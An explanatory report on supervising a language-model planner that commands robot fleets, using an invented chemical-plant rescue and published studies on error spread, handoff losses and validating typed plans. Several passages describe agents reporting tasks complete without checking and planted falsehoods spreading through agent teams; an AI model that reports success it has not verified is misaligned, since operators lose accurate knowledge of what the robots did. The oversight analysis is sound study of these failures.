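# Overseeing a Language Model That Commands Many Robots

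## How one language model commands many robots

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text, such as answers, plans, program code, or commands in a fixed format. An agent is such a model combined with software that runs it in a loop, lets it call tools, and feeds the results back to it. Researchers have been connecting agents to robots for several years, and some systems put one model in charge of many robots at once. A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, the model breaks it into tasks, and the robots carry them out.

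This report calls the language model that commands the robots the planner, though many papers call it the orchestrator. An executor is a robot, or the software agent on it, that carries out a task from the planner. A fleet is all the robots under one planner, whatever their types. The planner rarely controls motors directly. It calls skills, which are tested abilities such as "go to this place" or "pick up this object", each with a name and inputs to fill in. A brief is the message the planner sends to tell one executor what to do.

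One early system, Google's PaLM-E, split planning from moving because its robots had too little computing power to run the large model. PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, wrote English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model on the robot turned them into motion. Four months later, Google's RT-2 dropped the smaller model (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). RT-2 ran in a data centre and sent the robot a new string of numbers for every few inches of arm movement. Google DeepMind's AutoRT, from January 2024, was an early step from one robot to many. Its language models proposed tasks for up to 20 robots at a time in office buildings, largely to collect training data.

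### One instruction, followed through

In an invented example, an explosion has damaged a chemical plant, and the fire service sends in 20 robots: twelve four-legged walkers, six small drones and two tracked machines with arms. One operator sits outside the fence with a map, the video feeds and a chat window to the planner. A pipe is leaking solvent at the east end of the north hall. The operator types, "check the north hall for people and keep everyone away from the leak".

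The planner must first work out what tasks the sentence contains and which of them must wait for others. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes CoMuRoS, a system whose central model sorts every request into one of four kinds: tasks that robots can do separately, tasks that must follow one another, tasks that need closely coordinated movement (such as three robots carrying one box) and tasks the team cannot do. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that draws a graph of sub-tasks and marks those that can run in parallel. If an order is vague, such as "tidy up", this planner can have a robot take a closer look before committing to a plan. In the invented plant, the search and the cordon around the leak can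 start together, but no robot can lead a survivor out until another has found one.

The next step is to assign tasks to robots. CoMuRoS takes each robot's abilities from a configuration file. Another system, EMOS, builds a "Robot Resume" from the robot's technical model, which the robot's own agent uses to judge whether the robot can do the job. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), which describes EMOS, argues that in general, routing works only if the dispatcher has accurate information about what each executor can and cannot do. If the file for the invented fleet wrongly lists a walker as sealed against solvent, every later step will rely on that mistake.

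Dispatch is the moment a command leaves the planning software and reaches a robot. Designers differ on how much control over dispatch to give the planner. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), the planner picks robots and skills from a fixed inventory and writes a workflow, but it has no connection to the robots' controllers. A separate program, the Robot Orchestrator, has that connection and acts as a dispatch gate, checking, among other things, that the chosen robot has the skill and that the step is the next one the workflow allows. This keeps the planner from using skills the robots don't have, but it can still write a bad plan using skills they do have.

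In CoMuRoS, each robot runs its own language model, which reads the brief and writes a short program using the robot's skills. While the program runs, the robot also watches for events and classifies each as relevant or irrelevant. When the experimenters threw a red object in front of one robot, it detected the object, classified it as irrelevant and sent nothing to the planner.

When an executor finishes, it sends a completion report. CoMuRoS allows three values: COMPLETED, IN PROGRESS and INTERRUPTED. Borate and colleagues let a skill set the value either from sensor feedback or by "open-loop logic", in which case the program can reach its last line and report success without checking the result. For the invented fleet, COMPLETED on "search bay 4" might mean that the robot's camera covered every corner, or only that the robot drove the route. For a stronger check, the system by He and colleagues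 has an agent compare pictures from before and after each step.

The loop repeats when something fails or something unexpected happens. In the design of He and colleagues, a robot whose grasp slips tries again, but if an object is out of its reach, the task goes back to the planner, which can bring in another robot. CoMuRoS handled a harder case on real robots. Experimenters knocked an object off the back of a four-legged robot while it was making a delivery. The planner told the robot to sit so that its wheeled teammate's arm could reach its back. The teammate put the object back, and both robots resumed their original tasks. This worked in 9 of 10 trials, and in the other the planner got the new sequence wrong.

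### Why habits from software fail here

Much of what engineers know about running agents comes from software, where a step usually takes seconds, a failed step can be rerun, and a saved copy restores whatever the agent broke. Engineers lose most of these advantages when an agent commands robots.

Robots take time to act, so a robot may accept a command minutes before completing it. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave one language model command of ten simulated drones. In their interface, an action call returns an acknowledgement, and the model must check the drone's state later to determine whether the action finished. In early runs, the models often assumed a task was complete without checking, or tried to end the mission with drones still in the air, which can leave them hovering as their batteries drain. The researchers added prompts that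 trigger when this happens. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeatedly flew the drones to the right places and then failed to land and disarm them.

Robots also move at the same time in a shared space, so plans that are each sensible can send two robots into the same doorway. Iannoli and colleagues tested this by giving each drone a distant slot in a star formation, so that paths were likely to cross. GPT-5.2 had three collisions in ten runs and GLM 4.7 had two. Qwen3 8B, the smallest model in the test, had far more.

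Many robot actions cannot be undone. If a machine in the invented plant forces a door and vapour drifts through, closing the door does not bring the vapour back. Replanning is a weak answer because it works only if there is still a way to succeed. Borate and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CoMuRoS, which replans to finish the task, and leave reasoning about unrecoverable failures to future work.

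### Fleets, swarms and the person in charge

In the stricter sense, a swarm is a group of robots coordinated mainly by local rules and local communication, with no central plan. In Boids, the classic software model, each simulated bird steers by its neighbours' positions and headings, and a flock forms without anyone having designed its path. Iannoli and colleagues call their ten drones a swarm, but the drones take their orders from one model, which makes them a centrally planned fleet. Unlike a swarm, a centrally planned fleet has a plan that an overseer can read before any robot moves, but it also has a single point where one mistake can enter and reach every robot.

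The person's role also varies, and the usual phrase "human in the loop" obscures how much. Scout AI, an American defence startup, filmed its Fury system commanding a ground vehicle and several drones. According to the company's press release (Scout AI, 2026), the system drew up a plan and waited for the commander's approval before executing it. It then redirected vehicles on its own as the situation changed, with a human "in the loop for supervision". The system would therefore wait if the person approving the plan was distracted, but would keep redirecting vehicles if the person supervising was.

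In CoMuRoS, the user acts as a supervisor who can interrupt at any time, but the robots do not wait for consent. When a simulated hospital patient says "I don't want it anymore," for example, the robot takes the meal back. Iannoli and colleagues had no one intervene during the mission. A checkpoint, where the mission stops until a person authorizes it to continue, can put the approver's job back into the middle of a mission.

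### What works in late 2026

There is some published evidence that language-model planners work on physical robots, but not much. The CoMuRoS hardware trials used three or four robots. Besides the dropped-object test, the robots carried a ball to its goal in all 8 runs, and in all 5 runs where the ball missed the box, the planner asked a human to put it in. CoMuRoS also tested planning for about 20 robots, but only in written scenarios. It used 22 scenarios with three tasks each, had language models produce the plans, and asked an expert whether each plan would succeed. The best model, Grok 3, averaged 0.91 out of 1. No robots moved in that test, so it measures planning and leaves out most of the ways a mission can fail.

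Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) ran 20 simulated robots in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, a setup closer to the invented plant. Depending on the configuration, between 70.0 and 87.3 percent of the planner's responses on 44 written test cases passed checks on structure and on selected requirements of the command. All 18 runs in a selected simulation series met their position-based conditions, though two of those were repeats that replaced incomplete runs after a software change. Separate traces showed problems, including an arrival report that left out a robot the command had asked for.

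The drone experiments of Iannoli and colleagues show most clearly how unevenly these planners perform. Each figure is the share of ten runs that succeeded, and the figures cover four of the six models tested.

| Mission | GPT-5.2 | GLM 4.7 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 20% | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Cover an area, without the tool | 100% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
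| Form a star | 60% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Read sensors, then decide whether to irrigate | 40% | 90% | 30% | 50% |

GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 20 percent with the tool to 100 percent without it, mostly because the test without the tool was easier to pass. With the tool, every drone had to reach its slot, land and disarm. Without it, a run passed if a single drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and nothing collided. The irrigation results are more worrying because GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek collected all the readings in 90 percent of runs but applied a simple threshold rule correctly in only 40 percent. GPT-5.2 tended to water when it should not have, and DeepSeek tended not to water when it should have.

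These models are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones can control a robot directly. In November 2026, Shao reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams after finding that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be applied to robots without modification. Later that month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general models control of one simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model had five practice episodes per task, then faced ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model always walked the robot to its goal, but across 90 dishwasher episodes the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the machine.

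Because of that unevenness, a planner commanding a fleet can probably rely on a skill like walking to a place, but should not rely in the same way on handling a loose object, even though the two look alike in a list of skills. The humanoid test involved only one robot, so none of this shows that the same models can run 20 at once.

Armed forces want one operator to command many drones, but so far they have announced more than they have shown evidence for. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that each military drone still needs at least one trained operator to steer it by remote control for all but the most basic tasks. In January, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) opened a challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch into commands for a whole fleet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software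 to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that in mid-November the Pentagon was still promising to publish results once the challenge ended.

Scout AI's February film shows a demonstration on real vehicles and terrain. TechSpot reported that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) planned the mission and delegated it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles, and that an explosive drone destroyed the target. The company's release gives no count of attempts or failures, so the film shows that such a mission can succeed but provides little evidence of how often one fails.

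### Three ways to miss a person in the north hall

If the mission in the invented plant ends with a worker still lying in the north hall, the operator could be dealing with any of three faults.

The failure may be an execution error. The planner interpreted the instruction correctly and sent a walker a correct brief to search the last bay, but dust coated the camera, and the walker reported the bay empty.

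The planner may misread the operator's intent and produce a plan that is valid and executable but does not do what the operator meant. For example, "everyone" could mean only people, or it could include robots. If the planner takes it to mean only people, it may route walking robots straight through the solvent, and they will track it across the hall. If the planner includes robots, it will keep the whole fleet away from the leak, and so away from the eastern bays where the worker is lying. The operator probably never considered the question. The robots can execute the commands that result from either reading, so a check that tests only whether commands are well formed will pass them all. Tuzov and colleagues caught a more obvious mismatch in simulation, when their software accepted a plan as structurally sound although it specified the wrong formation shape.

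Or it may be goal drift, where a mission begins correctly but gradually departs from its original goal. For the first half hour, the fleet searches and guards as the operator intended. Then a drone reports movement near the cordon, and the planner moves two walkers from the search to the leak. After another report, it moves two more. Each change is a reasonable response to the latest message, but after two hours sixteen robots are guarding the leaking pipe and four are looking for people.

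These faults may look much the same on the operator's screen, but they need different remedies. Sending a second robot with a clean lens fixes the execution error. It wouldn't fix the misreading, because the second robot would get the same order to stay out of the eastern bays. To notice the drift, the operator would have to compare the current assignments with the sentence typed two hours earlier. The planner's misreading of "everyone" can also affect more of the search than a dusty lens, since it can go out in 20 briefs at once, while the lens spoils the search of one bay.

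## Estimating how far a mistake will spread

Before deciding what to check, an overseer needs a rough idea of how many robots a mistake will reach. With one planner in charge, a mistake can spread in three ways. The planner can make it once and send it to many robots. Information can be lost each time one agent hands work to another. Or one robot can report something false, and the planner can build it into the plan all the others follow.

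An overseer can make a useful estimate with simple arithmetic, but needs error rates to do it. The measured rates below all come from software agents that search the web, write code or do sums, so they are only a starting point for a robot fleet.

### One fault, twenty wrong robots

Suppose that each of the 20 robots in the invented chemical plant independently gets its task wrong 5 percent of the time. On average, one robot per mission will be wrong, because 20 × 0.05 = 1. Now suppose that the robots make no errors of their own, but that a planner error causes all 20 to get their tasks wrong on 5 percent of missions. The average is still one wrong robot per mission. An operator who tracks only the average can't tell these two fleets apart, even though the first usually has two or fewer wrong robots on a mission and the second always has either none or 20.

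| Robots wrong on one mission | Independent errors | One planner fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 95% |
| At least 1 | 64% | 5% |
| At least 3 | 8% | 5% |
| At least 10 | about 1 in 100 million | 5% |

The figures for independent errors come from the binomial formula. The chance that exactly m of the 20 robots are wrong is C(20, m) × 0.05^m × 0.95^(20−m), where C(20, m) is the number of ways to pick m robots out of 20. Adding the terms from m = 10 to m = 20 gives about 0.00000001. The planner's column requires no formula because the whole fleet is either right or wrong.

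A common-cause failure occurs when one upstream fault makes many robots go wrong together. Trials can easily miss it. If the planner's fault has a 5 percent chance of appearing in each mission, there is a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) that it never appears in ten practice missions and the fleet looks flawless. If the robots' errors were independent, the chance of ten flawless missions would be only about 1 in 30,000, so the operator would almost certainly learn that the robots make mistakes.

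Spare robots don't help much either. Sending a second robot to every bay cuts the chance that no robot gets it right from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but only if their errors are independent. When the errors come from the planner misreading the instruction, both robots make the same mistake, so the chance stays at 5 percent.

Real fleets will have both shared and independent errors, and even a small share of shared errors accounts for most of the worst cases. If the planner causes only a tenth of each robot's 5 percent error rate, it misleads the whole fleet on 0.5 percent of missions. That is still roughly 400,000 times the chance of ten or more robots failing independently. Better cameras and grippers would lower the average number of errors in such a fleet but barely change the risk of a mass failure.

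A shared fault doesn't necessarily affect every robot. If the configuration file wrongly lists the 12 walkers as sealed against solvent, the error affects them but not the drones. If the planner misreads "everyone", the mistake can affect all 20 robots. An overseer can therefore estimate how far a mistake will spread by counting the robots that depend on the same file, map or interpretation of the operator's sentence.

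### What goes missing between one agent and the next

Work also passes along chains, such as the one from the operator's sentence through the brief and the robot's program to the completion report. If each handoff goes wrong with probability e, it goes right with probability 1 − e. If the handoffs are independent, all k of them go right with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

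1 − (1 − e)^k

If the chance of a mistake at each handoff, e, is 5 percent, a chain of four handoffs has a 19 percent chance of at least one mistake, and a chain of eight has a 34 percent chance.

The formula assumes that nobody fixes errors between handoffs. If each receiver noticed and fixed half of the errors, e would fall to 2.5 percent and the figure for four handoffs to about 10 percent. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If one misconception causes several bad handoffs, fewer chains will contain an error than the formula predicts, but those that do will tend to contain several.

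The best source for a realistic value of e is MAST, a taxonomy of fourteen ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. Mert Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025, along with labelled logs of more than 1,600 runs. It sorts the failures into three groups: poor specification of the system and its roles, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) counted the labels in 1,642 of these logs and found failures from each group in more than half of them. Misalignment between agents, which covers delegated work that goes off target, appeared in 53 percent.

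Those labels apply to whole runs, but an overseer wants a rate per brief. Rong He therefore counted the handoffs in 1,012 of the runs and estimated the error rate per brief that would make misalignment rise with the number of handoffs as it did. By this estimate, an agent understands a brief with probability 0.939 (95 percent interval 0.935 to 0.960), so about one brief in sixteen goes wrong. If the planner in the invented plant sends 20 independent briefs at that rate, at least one goes wrong 72 percent of the time (1 − 0.939^20 = 0.72), with a range of 56 to 74 percent across the interval. The chance that the mission fails is a different figure, because the 20 briefs run side by side and on average only 1.2 of them would be off target.

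The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Some agent frameworks (software kits for building teams of agents) fail often regardless of how many messages the agents exchange. Separating that tendency from the error rate per brief requires frameworks whose runs vary widely in their number of handoffs. Only Magentic and ChatDev varied enough, and only Magentic showed a clear rise in failures with more handoffs. The estimate also depends on which labels count as misunderstandings. If only derailed tasks and ignored input count, the estimated chance that a brief is understood rises to 0.977, and the chance of at least one bad brief in 20 drops to 37 percent. Failing runs also tend to loop and log extra handoffs, which makes briefs look worse than they are. So 72 percent is probably too pessimistic, even for software.

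*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models build software agents for businesses. In the paper's own setup, one agent interviewed a simulated client and then wrote instructions for a coding agent, which saw nothing else. In about 10 percent of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields didn't reach the coding agent. The strongest models didn't have this problem, which suggests that better planners will lose fewer of the details that can be copied straight into the instructions.

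Longer chains also fail more often in office work. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 300 tasks to a simulated company of eleven agents, each of which could use only its own department's tools. Many models could do the work of a single role but succeeded much less often when a task had to pass through several agents.

Findings also have to travel back up to the planner, and that is the main subject of Rong He's paper. It describes a team as a tree. At the bottom are N findings, such as a retrieved fact or a test result. Each agent above them reads b items, writes one summary and keeps any given item with probability

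r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

Here C is the chance that a single item survives one summary, and δ (delta) sets how quickly survival falls as the pile of items grows. If one agent reads everything, the expected number of surviving findings is N × r(N), which is C × N^(1−δ). With k layers of agents, each reads only b = N^(1/k) items, but a finding has to survive k summaries. The expected number is then N × r(b)^k. Since b^k = N, this simplifies to

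C^k × N^(1−δ)

The part that depends on the number of findings is the same in both cases, so splitting a large set of findings among several agents doesn't recover what one agent would lose from the whole set. Each added layer also multiplies the number of surviving findings by C again.

Rong He measured C at 0.571 on 16,082 web searches by checking which search results the agent mentioned in its next message. He measured δ at 0.34 on logs of 600 research tasks. An extra layer also needs its own briefs, so it multiplies the number of findings that get through by 0.571 × 0.939, or 0.536. Taken literally, these figures mean that if the invented plant put squad leaders between the robots and the planner, 54 percent as many findings would reach the planner. A second layer of squad leaders would cut that to 29 percent.

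Nobody should take the model that literally. A research agent ignores many search results because it has no use for them, and the measurement counts those as losses. A planner reading 20 short reports about empty bays would presumably keep far more. Robot software can still lose information as reports move up, as the incomplete arrival report in the simulation by Tuzov and colleagues showed. An overseer can take from the model that losses multiply with each layer of summaries, so there should be a good reason for each layer.

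### When one robot's error gets into the plan

One such reason is that a layer can shield the planner. In the hypothetical plant, a walker with dust on its lens reports that bay 4 is empty. If the planner marks the bay as searched, it will send no other robot to check, and 19 robots with clean lenses will act on the walker's mistake.

Rong He includes this risk in the same model. Only the top agent keeps its working memory for the whole task, so a false item that enters it stays there. Suppose 100 reports come in, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong. A planner that reads all of them has a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) of taking in nothing false. If it reads ten summaries instead, the chance is 82 percent (0.98^10), assuming that a summary of ten reports is no more likely to be wrong than a single report. That assumption is optimistic about the squad leaders' summaries. Rong He also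 assumes that any false item ruins the whole task, but acknowledges that this is too harsh.

A planner that filters out most false reports can still end up with a bad plan, because a fleet sends so many reports. If each of the 20 robots makes a false report on 5 percent of missions, and the planner lets one in ten of those into the plan (an invented rate), the chance that at least one gets through on a given mission is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^20, or about 10 percent. With 40 robots it would be 18 percent. Adding robots raises this risk, though it doesn't necessarily make the planner's own misreadings more common.

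A false value seems to be hard to remove once it enters a model's work. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps and counted how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reached the right answer in 30 runs per fault. When a tool broke, Claude did the arithmetic itself and recovered every time. When an instruction was ambiguous, it recovered in 30 percent of runs. It never recovered from a corrupted value in the working memory, conflicting results from earlier steps, or acting too early. Retrying didn't help, because the bad value was still there on the next attempt.

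The pattern held under some changes to the test. When Chen and colleagues reworded the same sums as a loan application, recovery from tool faults fell to 70 percent and recovery from ambiguous instructions rose to 40 percent, while the other three recovery rates stayed at zero. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting results in 10 percent of runs. The hidden faults and ambiguous instructions did more damage in longer chains, spoiling an average of 0.93 later stages in a chain of three and 4.67 in a chain of seven. Part of that growth comes from the test's design, since each stage uses the number from the stage before. A single Claude agent did all the stages, so the experiment shows how a bad value moves through dependent steps but gives little evidence about how separate agents would treat each other's claims.

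In a follow-up test, Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct value from the previous stage and permission to fix what it found, and it recovered from 67 percent of the hidden faults. With permission alone, it recovered from 8 percent. If this holds for fleets, a picture from a second robot will help far more than asking the planner to think again about bay 4.

### Does a planner in the middle contain errors or spread them?

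Two of the larger studies seem to disagree about how a central agent affects errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that a central agent limits them. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that in hub-shaped teams, where every message passes through one agent, a single error can spread to the whole team almost at once.

Kim and colleagues tested five ways of organizing agents on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same so that differences in results would come from how the agents were organized. The standard teams had three workers. The table shows the average share of tasks solved, a measure of error amplification, and the change in success relative to a single agent on two of the task sets, PlanCraft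 and Finance Agent. PlanCraft requires planning the steps to craft items in Minecraft, and Finance Agent consists of research questions for a financial analyst.

| Organization | Tasks solved | Trace-level amplification | PlanCraft | Finance Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | baseline | baseline |
| Separate agents, answers joined without checking | 37.0% | 17.2 | −70% | +57% |
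| Equal agents that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | −42% | +75% |
| Central agent with some contact between workers | 45.2% | 5.1 | −39% | +73% |
| Central agent that checks and combines | 46.3% | 4.4 | −50% | +81% |

The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate how much extra work coordination failures create from the amount of text in the logs of runs (traces). They aren't failure rates, so multiplying a robot's error rate by either one would give a meaningless number. A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, so a team couldn't fail 17 times as many. The separate agents failed 63.0 percent, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and the teams with a checking central agent failed 53.7 percent, almost the same as the single agent. (The paper puts the ratio of team to single-agent failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, a little above what its own averages imply.)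 The trace-level factor also had no significant effect of its own when Kim and colleagues used it with other measures to predict success.

The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that someone should look at the workers' answers before combining them. Kim and colleagues also measured how often agents left out information that they had already established and now needed. The rate of these omissions was 8.3 percent with a central agent, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 percent, and contradictions also became rarer.

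Every kind of team, including those with checking, did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, where the tasks are sequential. The logs show that the teams did worse because they divided work unnecessarily. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the item. A centrally run team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though only the crafting needed doing. The team spent its fixed budget on messages about a task that one agent could have finished in three turns. Teams did far better than one agent on finance questions, which split into parts that agents can research at the same time.

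Xie and colleagues planted one falsehood, an outdated notice about where some data had moved, in teams of three or four agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six popular frameworks. In five, the error reached every agent, even though some of the teams included a reviewer. In the sixth, it reached an average of 89 percent of agents. The error moved along chains one agent at a time. In hub-shaped teams, the count jumped as soon as the central agent accepted the error, and in one framework, LangGraph, the error had reached most of the team by the second message. It spread almost as fast in teams where every agent reads everything, reaching all of them within three messages.

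To explain the speed, Xie and colleagues borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. In each round, an agent that reads a message from an agent holding the error picks it up with probability β (beta), and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ (a different delta from the one above). An error that starts small will tend to grow if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ (rho) is a number that rises with how densely the agents are connected. For a hub that exchanges messages with n workers, ρ is the square root of n. A planner with 20 robots has a ρ of about 4.5, so the agents would have to drop errors about four and a half times as readily as they pick them up. If all 21 read each other's messages, ρ would be 20.

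The model fitted the researchers' tests on five agents well, but those tests tracked a meaningless codeword. An agent can copy a codeword without believing anything, so the fitted rates may not hold for a false claim. The condition also fails for a one-way chain. It predicts no growth there because ρ is zero, but the codeword reached 92 percent of the chain.

In one study central agents contained errors, and in the other they passed errors to everyone, most likely because the errors began in different places. Xie and colleagues tested this in two hub-shaped frameworks by planting the same falsehood in either the central agent or a worker. The infection rate was 100 percent in both frameworks when the falsehood started in the central agent. When it started in a worker, the rate was 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. Since the team and the falsehood were the same, the starting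 point must account for most of that gap. This makes sense because workers take the central agent's messages as orders, while the central agent treats theirs as material to evaluate.

That explanation fits what Kim and colleagues found if most errors in their teams began with the workers and the central agent caught some of them. But they measured extra work instead of how far errors spread, and they never planted an error in the central agent, so their results can't confirm it.

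One of their side experiments seems to conflict with the idea that the central agent's mistakes matter most, which would make a strong model more useful at the centre than among the workers. They mixed strong and weak models in centrally run teams doing web research. In all three model families, the team did slightly better with a weak model in charge of strong workers than with a strong model in charge of weak ones (0.42 against 0.37 for Claude, for example).

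The arithmetic of common-cause failures could reconcile the two. Workers do most of the work and make most of the mistakes, so their quality can determine a team's average performance. The central agent may make mistakes rarely and still cause most of the missions in which the whole team fails. An overseer who chooses a planner by its average score could miss that difference, and these averages don't show how often a whole team failed together.

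### Which findings to take to a robot fleet

None of these experiments used robots, and most of the teams had between three and five agents. Some of the models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Kim and colleagues tested, are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Some of the results apply better than others to 20 robots in a chemical plant.

The arithmetic carries over completely to robots once somebody has measured the error rates and worked out which errors the robots share. Where a mistake starts should matter here too, because a fleet with one planner is organized like the hub-shaped software teams. If anything, a robot is in a worse position to object. A walker ordered to "search bays 1 to 8" can't tell that the operator also wanted bays 9 to 12 unless the brief includes the original instruction.

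Hidden errors that survive a retry should be at least as much of a problem for robots. A software agent that repeats a step with a bad value wastes a few seconds, while a robot that searches the wrong bay again wastes minutes and battery charge. The perfect recovery from broken tools probably won't carry over to robots, because Claude could do the sum itself when the calculator failed, but a robot can't replace its own jammed gripper that way. Its closest substitute is a teammate with a free arm, as when a second robot put back the dropped object in the CoMuRoS trials.

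The losses of 39 to 70 percent on sequential planning are weak evidence about splitting up a search, because one agent could do the whole PlanCraft task alone, while searching the north hall in time takes more than one walker. The result is more relevant to designs in which several language models plan one rescue together and the steps have to happen in order. Even then, the experiment would need repeating with robots before anyone relied on the size of the loss. The 0.939 chance that an agent understands a brief and the share of errors that a central agent stops would also need measuring again with robots. An overseer can use these figures to decide what to measure, but has to get the values from the fleet's own logs.

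Robots can also spread errors physically, which these software tests couldn't capture. Two walkers with wrong briefs can meet in a doorway and block it for a third whose brief was right. The third robot has received no false message, so checking its brief would not reveal the problem. But the physical world sometimes exposes a mistake that software would let through. If the planner sends a walker through a door that the explosion has buried, the walker will stop at the rubble, and the operator will find out that the map is wrong.

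## Checking that the plan means what the operator meant

A planner's misreading is easiest to catch and correct before any robot moves, while it is still a few lines of text in one place. Software can do part of this check alone, but a well-formed plan can still differ from what the operator asked for.

### From a sentence to a typed plan

Robots can't act on a loose sentence, so the planner usually turns it into a typed plan, a structured list of robots, actions and goals that ordinary software can parse. "Typed" means that each entry must be of a fixed kind, such as the name of a known robot or a place on the map. In the invented plant, the operator wrote "check the north hall for people and keep everyone away from the leak". The planner might turn that into this:

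```
{"parallel": [
  {"action": "search",
   "robots": ["walker_1", "walker_2", "walker_3", "walker_4"],
   "places": ["bay_1", "bay_2", "bay_3", "bay_4",
              "bay_5", "bay_6", "bay_7", "bay_8"],
   "target": "people"},
  {"action": "guard",
   "robots": ["drone_1", "drone_2"],
   "places": ["leak_cordon"],
   "keep_out": ["people", "robots"]}
]}
```

A program can confirm that the walkers have a "search" skill, that walker_3 exists and that bay_8 is on the map. This plan passes all of those tests. But the planner treated "everyone" as including robots, so the plan leaves out bays 9 to 12 at the east end of the hall, including bay 11, where the injured worker is.

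Tuzov and colleagues use a similar format for their simulated fleet. Their planner can move a set of robots to a set of goals, assemble a formation, disband it, or do nothing and say why it is referring the matter to a person. It can arrange these actions in sequence or in parallel, and a sequence stops at the first failure. The model also writes the operator a reply in ordinary language with each plan. The software acts only on the plan, so an operator who reads only the reply hasn't checked what the robots will do.

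### Four questions with separate answers

Tuzov and colleagues split the question of whether a plan is "correct" into four questions, and a yes to one implies nothing about the others. Every kind of mismatch could occur in the invented plant.

| Question | What a yes could mean | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan well formed? | Every robot, skill and place in it exists | It covers only 8 of the 12 bays |
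| Does it match the request? | It covers all 12 bays | Rubble blocks the way into bay 10 |
| Can the robots physically do it? | Every route is open and wide enough | The routes lead to the wrong hall |
| Did the specified events happen? | A walker reached every bay in the plan | The plan left out four bays |

The study's 44 written cases mostly tested whether plans were well formed. Five fairly small models running on a local computer passed between 70.0 and 87.3 percent, with five attempts at each case. The best result from a larger hosted model was 95.0 percent. In one case that names the robots and their destinations, the checks cover the robots' names and the number of distinct goals but ignore the coordinates, so a plan could pass while sending every robot to the wrong place.

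In the simulation runs, the fleet had to visit places and carry loads on a floor about 67 metres by 38. Only nine or ten of the robots moved more than half a metre in any of the selected runs. The software counted a load as delivered after detecting the same robot first in the pickup zone and later in the drop-off zone.

For a command such as "Move cargo from Security to Admin", the planner sometimes sent an unnecessary second robot to the pickup. This fault appears in saved plans from three of the 13 selected runs with a language model. Both assignments were valid under the plan format, and all three runs completed every task because the event check passed if one robot made the trip. An operator would not have seen the fault in the results. In the invented plant, the extra robot might be a walker that should have been searching a bay.

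The researchers wrote a rule that keeps the robot with the onward trip and removes the extra one. With the larger of the two language models, only three of the first five runs on the shorter mission had finished, and the other two had stalled with four of five tasks done. The researchers added the rule to the software before the two replacement runs, so 18 completed runs out of 18 is not a success rate. Tuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the selected series can't show how often missions succeed or whether the rule made the difference.

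Their formation case is closer to a misread intent. An operator asked for a column, and the planner correctly placed three followers 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres behind the leader. Later in the same session, after asking for one robot to be moved into position, the operator requested the column again. This time the planner placed the followers to the leader's left and right, in a side-by-side line 4.5 metres wide. The validator accepted the plan and the robots formed up. The error became apparent only on the next move, when the route planner found no path for a group that size, and in an open yard it might have gone unnoticed.

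The opposite happened in another run. The plan did specify a column, but one robot ended up 1.97 metres from its slot, outside the half-metre tolerance, so the software would not complete the formation.

Other systems can also produce plans that are valid but not correct. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) turned spoken or typed commands for simulated swarms into behaviour trees, which are branching programs of actions and conditions. Its parser rejects any tree that is malformed or uses an action outside a fixed list. Given instructions but no worked examples, a model with 10 billion parameters produced no acceptable trees for 50 test commands. After it was trained on 2,063 examples, 72 percent of its trees passed the parser.

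That is a large improvement in form, but the robots would not necessarily carry out 72 percent of commands correctly. One test scenario tells the robots to wander until they detect a target, approach it and turn red to signal success. A tree that wrongly turned them red at the start would still use only permitted actions, so the parser would accept it. Majeed and Majid also scored how closely the text of each tree matched a reference tree, but differently written trees can produce the same behaviour. They leave it to future work to check trees against the user's intent and to score them by whether the robots complete the task.

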